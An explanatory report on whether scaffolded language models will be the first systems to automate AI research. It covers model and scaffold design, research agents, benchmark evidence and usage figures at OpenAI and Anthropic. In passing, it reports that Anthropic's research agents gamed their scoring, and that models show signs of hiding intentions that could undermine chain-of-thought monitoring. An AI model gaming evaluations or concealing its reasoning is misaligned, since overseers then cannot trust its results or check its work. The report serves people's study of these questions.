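# Will the first AI systems to automate AI research be scaffolded language models?

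## What exactly is the claim, and what would prove it wrong?

AI researchers try to make AI systems better by thinking of ideas, writing code to test them, running experiments on large clusters of chips and deciding from the results what to try next. The leading AI companies already give part of this work to AI systems, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists public statements from several of them about automating the rest. Today these systems are scaffolded language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and run inside software that lets them operate a computer. Many forecasts assume that the first AI systems to automate the whole job will also be scaffolded language models. This assumption is called the continuity claim. In rival forecasts, a different network design or training method gets there first.

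Testing the claim requires defining two of its terms. "Language model" can describe almost any future system, and "automate" can mean anything from fixing bugs to running a laboratory.

### How the present systems work

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers that turn an input into an output. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of setting the weights. Developers feed the network an enormous amount of mostly human-written text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have it predict each next token. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is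 a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues the text it is given.

Most of these models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. In "the server crashed because it ran out of memory", attention lets the network connect "it" with "server".

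Reinforcement learning came next. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the steps behind high scores more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first wave, in which scores came from human preferences, to 2022–2024. That wave turned base models into usable assistants. From 2024 on, developers relied more on tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass tests. This shifted the aim of training from predicting what a person would write to getting the task right.

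One product of that second wave was a much better chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes part of its own input, so the text also serves as working memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle as an example: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned? A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and then justified it. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

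The last piece is the scaffold, also called a harness. A model alone keeps nothing from one call to the next and can only turn text into more text. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, therefore write an agent as a pair, *A* = (*θ*, *Σ*), where *θ* is the model's weights and *Σ* is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. If a researcher asks an agent why a training run crashed, the scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools, and the model writes a command to open the log file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model reports an answer or the scaffold stops it.

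### The five parts of the claim

Someone who predicts "more of the same" is making at least five predictions, and each can fail while the others hold. For each prediction, the table lists a change that most people would call an ordinary improvement and one that would prove it wrong.

| Part of the claim | An improvement | A break |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | Developers add machine-written text, or spend more computing power on reinforcement learning afterwards | The system learns by acting in real or simulated environments and never pretrains on human text |
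| The transformer | Mixture-of-experts: each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks | A design without attention squeezes everything read so far into a running memory of fixed size |
| Reasoning written as text | Chains of thought grow longer, or terser | The model works problems through in its internal numbers and writes out only the result |
| Weights that stay fixed in use | The company ships a retrained model every month, and agents keep notes in files | Each copy's weights change as it works, so two copies on different projects turn into different models |
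| A scaffold outside the model | The agent rewrites its own prompts and tools | The network itself holds the memory, planning and control, and outside software only relays its keystrokes |

Some of these lines are blurrier than a table can show, including the one between fixed and changing weights. Developers already fine-tune models after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, so "fixed" means fixed between updates. If the time between updates shrinks gradually from a month to an hour, there is no obvious point at which the weights stop being fixed. A reasonable rule is that the fixed-weights part of the claim fails once a system's weights change because of what it learned earlier in the same project. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, described the systems of that time as having no way to build up information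 or skills over time as people do.

Pretraining raises a similar difficulty, because a company could spend most of its computing power on reinforcement learning and still start from a base model. This part of the claim holds if the system could not do research without its pretraining, however the company split its computing budget. The transformer part of the claim also has borderline cases, such as networks that mix attention with other mechanisms, or looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token.

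Only the first and last of the five parts are in the phrase "scaffolded language model". The other three describe what people usually have in mind when they use it. A network without attention that learned to predict text, for example, would still be a language model, and in a suitable scaffold it would satisfy the wording of the continuity claim. So there is a loose claim, which needs two parts to hold, and a strict claim, which needs all five. A forecaster who gave each part an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the strict claim at about 33% and the loose one at 64%. The parts are not really independent, since a company that moved reasoning out of text might well redesign the network to do it, but a single "yes" or "no" would still leave out most of what a forecaster believes.

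The difference matters for safety because much of what researchers know about keeping AI systems in check comes from studying the present kind, and several of their methods depend on one of the five parts. Tests before release are most informative when the system's weights don't change afterwards. A scaffold outside the model lets engineers log actions and withhold permissions. Written reasoning gives people and monitoring software something to read, and Chan and colleagues note that logs and chains of thought can make an AI system's work easier to audit than a person's. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, warns that such monitoring would become harder if AI systems began communicating in machine-optimised code, and adds that models already show signs of hiding their intentions. If the design stayed the same, researchers could at least repeat their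 experiments on the new system, though they couldn't safely rely on the old results, because a much stronger model may behave differently. If the design changed, they might have to invent new experiments just as AI took over the research.

### Three thresholds for "automating AI research"

Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research roughly from easiest to hardest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Three thresholds matter for the continuity claim, and they fall at different points in this ranking.

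The lowest is the research intern, a term from OpenAI, which announced in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still picks the question and decides what would count as an answer.

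An automated researcher carries out large projects mostly by itself. Fortune (2026) describes the system OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Even this system would work "under human supervision", according to OpenAI.

Full automation removes that person. Toner and colleagues use the term for a state in which AI systems drive the entire research process. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives a more measurable version: Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. This tests ability, which is what matters for the continuity claim. A company whose models passed might still keep its staff, out of caution or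 because a law required human approval.

Automating AI research takes more than writing code well. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario AI 2027, has separate milestones for an Automated Coder, which replaces a project's whole coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete as well. The researcher milestone also requires research taste, which is skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. If AI systems already have good taste when coding is automated, the second milestone follows soon after. If they don't, a laboratory could have unlimited automated programmers for years and still depend on the same few people to decide what to program.

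Whether AI had automated research at Anthropic by the autumn of 2026 depends on the threshold. It had roughly done so at the level of an intern, but it had not fully automated the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how the company uses AI in its own research. Human researchers remained in control, and much of the speed-up came from their using models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

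The continuity claim can also be true at one threshold and false at another. The interns of 2026 are scaffolded language models, so the claim is already true at the lowest threshold. Suppose these interns help people find a network design without attention, and a system of that design is the first that could run a laboratory alone. The strict claim would then be false at the highest threshold. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, illustrates this possibility with an imaginary laboratory of 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the current paradigm and 200 investigate new ones. Automated assistants speed up both groups. Success at the lowest threshold is therefore weak evidence about the highest, and the dispute is about the two higher thresholds.

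### What "first" means when automation comes by degrees

Ball also expects that no single recognisable event will mark the automation of AI research. Chan and colleagues describe a range from using AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that handle every stage. They add that people's work may shift along the way, for instance towards checking that experiments were run correctly. Dating the "first" system therefore requires choosing a point on that range.

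The share of tasks that AI does is a poor measure of how far AI research has been automated. Toner and colleagues discuss Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does nine tenths of the work, the factor cannot exceed ten, however large *s* is, because people still do the last tenth at their old pace. The share can also mislead because the set of tasks changes. In what Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie model, researchers keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. AI could then do 95% of the tasks on last year's list while people remained as central as before.

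Another possible test is the speed of AI progress. Besides its replacement test, Anthropic's policy counts the same threshold as met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly causing much of the change. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). Anthropic tightened the definition after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a lower bar. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes a comparable pair of tests from OpenAI: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a jump of a whole model generation caused by AI.

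A speed test can come out positive long before a replacement test does. In November 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra judged that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" line. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces her comment. Human researchers were still running the work at the time. A regulator may care most about speed, but a speed test does not identify the first system that could do the research without people.

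The first system past a threshold is the earliest one, at any company, that could keep the work of that threshold going at comparable cost if the people who used to do it left. The claim is about how that system is built when it crosses the threshold. Earlier coding assistants don't count, because the work would have stopped without their users, and neither do any systems that the first one goes on to design. If two kinds of system share the work, the test for each is whether the work could continue without it. Suppose language models write all the code, but a separate planner, trained without human text, chooses the experiments. If the laboratory could not run without the planner, the continuity claim has failed at full automation.

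The rule will be hard to apply because outsiders could learn that a company had automated its research well before they learned whether the system responsible was a transformer. The Indian Express reported that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were internal and unreleased, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public knows little about how developers build their most advanced systems.

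## What are today's AI research agents made of, and does their ability lie in the model or the scaffold?

The designs of several research agents are public, and three of them illustrate the range. All three put commercial language models inside ordinary software, and they differ mainly in how much that software prescribes what the model does.

If most of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold, better software around existing models might be enough to automate AI research, and the continuity claim would be close to settled. If most of it comes from the model, automating AI research will require better models, which leaves more time for a different kind of system to do it first.

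### One research cycle, step by step

The AI Scientist takes machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes two versions, one that extends a program supplied by people and one that writes its code from scratch. The second version divides the work among four models. OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and critiques code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the experiments, GPT-4o inspects the figures, and o4-mini helps review the paper.

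One of its runs dealt with shortcut learning, which happens when a network learns to rely on an easy but misleading clue. If most of the sevens in its training data are red, for example, a network may learn to call anything red a seven. The system proposed slowing learning in particular weights so that the network would rely less on such clues.

To get an idea like this, the scaffold prompts o3 with a broad theme, and o3 writes a proposal much like a paper's abstract, with a problem, a method and an expected result. The scaffold also connects the model to databases of research papers, which it searches before revising the proposal to avoid repeating existing work.

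Claude Sonnet 4 then writes a plan for an experiment and the Python code to carry it out. In the shortcut run, the first program built a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours. The scaffold runs the code for up to one hour. If the program crashes, the scaffold saves the error message and marks the attempt as buggy. If it finishes, the system plots the results, and GPT-4o checks the plots for faults such as missing legends. Attempts with bad plots also count as buggy.

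Next, o3 criticises the code, and the scaffold stores the attempt as a node in a tree, together with its measurements and errors. A model then either debugs a broken attempt or refines a working one, and several branches can grow at once. The scaffold's progress manager takes this search through four stages: a basic working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of the method to see which ones mattered. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising attempt, and the scaffold starts the next stage from there. In the shortcut run, the system went on to repair a training crash, tune the method and test it on pictures of faces and birds.

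The models supplied the ideas, code and judgements, and the scaffold supplied the order of work, the memory and the stopping rules.

With the organisers' consent, the team sent three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which was high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team itself judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

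The team also filtered the system's output at each stage, picking papers that fitted the workshop, had working code and followed the format, but did not edit them. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, along with others and at a greater total cost. But somebody would still have had to find them, so the scores describe the system's best work rather than its usual work.

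The team also ran the system with models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and had an automated reviewer score the papers. This reviewer predicts real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. Newer models produced better papers, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.517). However, the comparison pools papers from both versions of the system, so a better scaffold may explain part of the rise. Scores also rose when more computing power let the tree search run more experiments.

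### Nine agents without a fixed procedure

Anthropic's automated researchers had far fewer instructions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, a small model taught a larger one to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

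The agents tried to raise a number called performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of the same student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct answers. If the student instead learns only from the teacher and scores 75%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

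Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour, which is low for research of this kind. The comparison was uneven, because two people can't work 800 hours in a week and these two were tuning known methods.

The scaffold gave each agent a sandbox (an isolated computer to work in), some ready-made code, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its predictions. It didn't set the order of their work. During development the team had tried a fixed workflow, in which agents proposed an idea, planned, coded, ran a small test, trained in full and analysed the results. Agents did worse with this workflow than without one. Without the workflow, an agent would often check a doubtful assumption with an experiment that needed little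 compute before training in full. With it, agents went straight to the next step. The team saw this pattern in many development runs but didn't confirm it at full scale.

Human guidance did help when people gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. The group then improved faster and finished higher. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches.

The results transferred only in part. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. One of the top methods, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. These tests on new data are a better guide to what the agents achieved than the 0.97, because the agents had found ways to game the scoring and could submit answers as often as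 they liked.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, kept the models fixed and let an agent improve the scaffold. Their system, Weco AI's AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and sees a score after each attempt. In the outer loop, a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the inner agent's own code.

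The outer agent could change how the inner agent searched, what went into its prompts, how it kept track of earlier attempts and which solution it submitted. The outer agent could not change the models, the budget for each task or the rule for accepting a rewrite. Under that rule, a new version replaced the old one only if it had a higher average score on data the inner agent never saw.

Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven passed. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs also made progress, with two and four accepted rewrites. The team then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

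| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation problems from programming contests, contest rating) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions, percentile) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather-forecasting code, gain in skill) | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

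The lead over Weco's production agent is small compared with the margins of error on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, but large on the other two benchmarks.

The starting agent had two weaknesses. It always built on its highest-scoring attempt, so it tended to polish one approach, and it put the whole history of the run into most of its prompts. The final agent spread its attempts over five styles of solution, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, using a standard method for balancing exploration against refinement. Every five steps, it also tried to improve its best solution so far using a different style. It replaced the full history with short summaries, which made prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run, leaving room for more attempts within a fixed budget.

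For such gains to speed up, improved agents would also have to be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with Weco's production agent in the same role. Over three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and individual runs varied too much for the team to draw a conclusion.

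### Can a scaffold add ability that the model lacks?

Some critics expect gains like these to run out. In their view, the hardest parts of research are coming up with a hypothesis worth testing and working out what a surprising result means, and both depend on the model itself. A scaffold can prompt the model for a hundred hypotheses, look up papers and run the tests. But if the model would never produce the right hypothesis, or couldn't pick it out from the hundred, calling the model more times won't help.

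Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give this argument a mathematical form. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where a sharper tool extends what the hands can do without making them more dexterous. Let *V*\*(*W*) be the best quality that a model with frozen weights *W* can reach in any scaffold it could build, and *V*₀ the quality it starts from. If round *t* of revision adds a gain *η*ₜ, then

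*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ *V*\*(*W*) − *V*₀

and the gains must shrink towards zero. The result follows almost at once from the assumption that a ceiling exists. How high it is remains unknown, and a ceiling well above the best human researchers would be no obstacle to automation. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would add capabilities to the scaffold one at a time while the model stays the same, but they haven't run it.

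A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computing steps it can do in a row before it must write a token. A scaffold removes that limit by calling the model repeatedly and keeping track of the answers. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) use the problem of finding a path through a network to prove that such a scaffold can make a real difference.

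A scaffold can help a model work out whether any route leads from A to B on a map of one-way streets. The model only has to tell whether a street runs directly from one junction to another. The scaffold keeps track of which junctions it has reached and which it has yet to explore, and queries the model about each in turn until it reaches B or runs out of junctions. This always gives the right answer. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds (NL ⊄ TC⁰, roughly that path-finding needs more steps in sequence than a circuit of fixed depth can provide), no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve every such puzzle by itself, even with a short chain of thought.

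Gai and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They put Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in a scaffold that made 85 calls per problem to generate and merge solutions to competition mathematics, and it got 43.6% right. They then trained the same model on transcripts of this process to do it all in one pass, and its accuracy levelled off near 36%. Starting from a model more than twice the size closed the gap. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, training a model to write a longer chain of thought had the same effect.

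The two arguments are compatible because a scaffold can make up for a lack of steps but can't easily make up for a missing idea unless the idea comes from elsewhere. In the street-map example, the person who wrote the scaffold already knew the search method. AIDE² shows that a language model can sometimes supply the idea, though the search method it added was also already known.

### What happens when only one of them changes?

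The most direct evidence on AI research comes from *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 36 tasks such as improving a model or speeding up code for graphics chips. Each attempt could last 2 to 12 hours. It ran three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, in Anthropic's Claude Code, in their own makers' scaffolds and in the open-source OpenCode. When models were scored on the best of three attempts, changing the scaffold moved no model's score by more than 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of the models never changed. Average scores moved by up to 0.055.

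Changing the model made a bigger difference. Seven models in the same scaffold differed by up to 0.122 in their best scores and 0.237 in their average scores. On these tasks, the scaffold mainly affected how reliably an agent reached results that the model was already capable of. Originality was rare with every model. Among 252 top solutions, the team counted three whose core idea clearly went beyond established approaches.

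Li, Yang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite a scaffold over four rounds. Average scores rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for the rewriting and by 0.06 on similar tasks, but did not clearly rise on other kinds of task. The AIDE² results transferred more widely, perhaps because that system selected its rewrites on a more varied set of tasks.

Elaborate commercial scaffolds don't necessarily beat simple ones. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with a simple scaffold that loops between acting and reading the result in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, or about half. GPT-5 had a longer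 time horizon with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of them.

Scaffolds have made a larger difference in some tests of ordinary software work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, fixed between 33.6% and 53.6% of the bugs depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, released in 2025, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. With one very simple scaffold, the score rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% for Opus 4.5. The narrower range for newer models may be due to their high scores, which leave less room for differences, rather than to scaffolds mattering less as models improve. Scaffolds can still make a large difference for recent models. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages,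 Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92% of the time in Claude Code and 70% in Codex.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and the scaffold, using newer models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each combination solved on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
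| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The model matters more than the scaffold overall, partly because some of the models tested are much weaker than the others. Switching models within a scaffold changes the score by up to 43 to 54 points, depending on the scaffold, compared with up to 6 to 27 points for switching scaffolds, depending on the model. But which of the two strongest models scores higher depends on the scaffold. Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in PI. On an easier set of general terminal tasks, the choice of scaffold made about as much difference as the choice of model.

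Some of the largest gaps have mundane causes. When Li, Zhou and colleagues read through a sample of runs, they found that the models had initiated 180 of 192 responses to errors. The outcome often depended on whether the scaffold had passed the error back in a usable form. PI sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs stalled on a command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs, most of them because Kimi K3 kept leaving out part of an edit command. A mismatch between scaffold and task can do even more harm. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a short version of SWE-bench in a scaffold built for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one.

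A scaffold can change the cost of solving a task without changing the model's ability to solve it. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold between scaffolds, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. The automation thresholds in Anthropic's policy and in the continuity claim both require AI systems to do the work at a competitive cost, so a better scaffold could move a model past such a threshold without making it more capable.

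The strongest evidence that ability lies in the scaffold comes from a further test of AIDE². On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 a run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a far more expensive model, scored 1,796 in the starting scaffold. Part of the gap may come from a defect in the starting scaffold. It kept lengthening its prompts, and 48 of its runs broke off when the text exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold gave Fable 5 no clear gain.

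A poor scaffold can waste much of a good model's ability, and fixing the scaffold can look like a leap in that ability. When the scaffolds are competent, the choice of model usually matters more on hard tasks than the choice of scaffold. Better scaffolds will probably bring automation somewhat closer, but there is little evidence that they alone could turn the models of 2026 into automated researchers.

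### How work moved from the scaffold into training

The division of work between model and scaffold has also changed. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) divides agents into two kinds. In a pipeline-based agent, hand-written logic decides when to call the model and what to do with its output. In a model-native agent, the model has learned to make those decisions itself.

Planning was one of the first jobs to move from the scaffold into the model. Some early agents used a separate planning program, and later ones relied on prompts that told the model to think step by step. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to plan through reinforcement learning. R1's training rewarded final results, so nobody had to write out the correct steps.

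Tool use also moved from prompts into training. Developers once wrote prompts that made a model cycle through a thought, an action and an observation. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned during training when to use a tool and which one. Whole products changed in the same way. Google's first Deep Research agent, which searches the web and writes reports, followed a sequence of steps its developers had designed, while OpenAI's version was a fine-tuned o3 that worked out its own search strategy.

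Control over delegation to other agents is also moving from the scaffold to the model. Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, follows a fixed routine before every action: one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. In Claude Code, the main agent chooses when to start helper agents. Sang and colleagues expect collaboration between agents to become a trained skill too.

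Developers can train a model inside a particular scaffold, which makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe Polar, a system that trains models inside existing scaffolds. The same model gained 0.6 points when trained in its maker's own scaffold and 22.6 points when trained in Codex. A plausible explanation is that the model could already use its maker's scaffold well but had to learn to use Codex. If so, some of a scaffold's apparent quality is the model's learned skill at using it, which is stored in the weights.

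These changes have made "scaffolded" a weaker description. For a 2023 agent, it meant that a program controlled when the model planned and when it looked something up, while for Anthropic's nine AI researchers it meant that the models had computers, a shared forum and a server that marked their work. If this trend continued far enough, the fifth part of the continuity claim, that there is a scaffold outside the model, would become false, perhaps without anybody noticing when.

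Memory is still some way from that point. Researchers have built models that learn when to store or retrieve information, and a few that keep memories inside the network, but the agents in this section relied on outside software to manage their logs, files and summaries. Gai and colleagues also found that a model could absorb the benefits of its scaffold only by growing larger or reasoning for longer. Developers can put a scaffold around a larger model too, which is another reason to expect some scaffold to remain.

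## How much AI research do these systems already do?

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research range from about 2 times to 52 times because they measure different things. Some are based on how long agents run or how much code they write, others on what employees believe, and one on how fast a single small program runs. The rate at which a company's new models improve is the measure closest to research, and it gives a figure near the bottom of the range. Nearly all the data come from OpenAI and Anthropic, or from outsiders they gave access to.

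### Agent hours at OpenAI

When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built a research intern, it also published figures on how its researchers use agents. At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using agents every day, and that usage would have cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. At the 90th percentile, it would have cost more than $7,000 a day.

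The research organisation now used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The ratio could overstate agents' contribution, because an agent that spends an afternoon on a dead end adds as much running time as one that spends it finding the bug holding up a training run. It could just as easily understate their contribution, because agents can do some work much faster than people.

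To find out what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted the text they produced using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases:

- deciding what to work on and where to put resources
- designing ideas and technical specifications
- building code and datasets
- running training and tests
- analysing the results
- communicating findings and decisions

In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

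That small fraction is weaker evidence than it seems, because planning would take up a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it. A decision to drop a project can fit in a sentence, while the code for the project might have taken hundreds of thousands of tokens. OpenAI's description of how it works is more informative. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

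OpenAI also had an AI agent judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The analysis covered only tasks whose outcome the judge could determine, which probably leaves out some of the more exploratory work.

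OpenAI's definition of a research intern includes no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need, but a system that needs several corrections a day saves much less time than one that needs none.

Some of the more convincing signs are small changes in how often researchers ask each other for help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents. The company expects overall progress to lag behind figures like these, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers'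 time and computing power will remain limited.

### Code and speed at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

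We can't convert either percentage into a speed-up because, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out, nobody knows the conversion rate. An engineer who dictates every line to a model and then corrects it may finish only slightly sooner than one who types the code.

Output per engineer is a better guide. The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Part of the increase is work nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is very unlikely to have paid someone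 to spend four years on them, so they didn't save four years of labour.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

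The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as Anthropic notes. Code that engineers have tuned for years leaves much less, so Claude's work does not make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster. Claude's progress over time is more informative. In less than a year, it went from slightly below a skilled person's result on this task to far above it. But the task suits an agent unusually well, because a person has already chosen the goal and every attempt gets an exact score.

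Claude has improved on messier work too. In May 2026 it succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended engineering problems, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals.

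### What eight times the code implies for research

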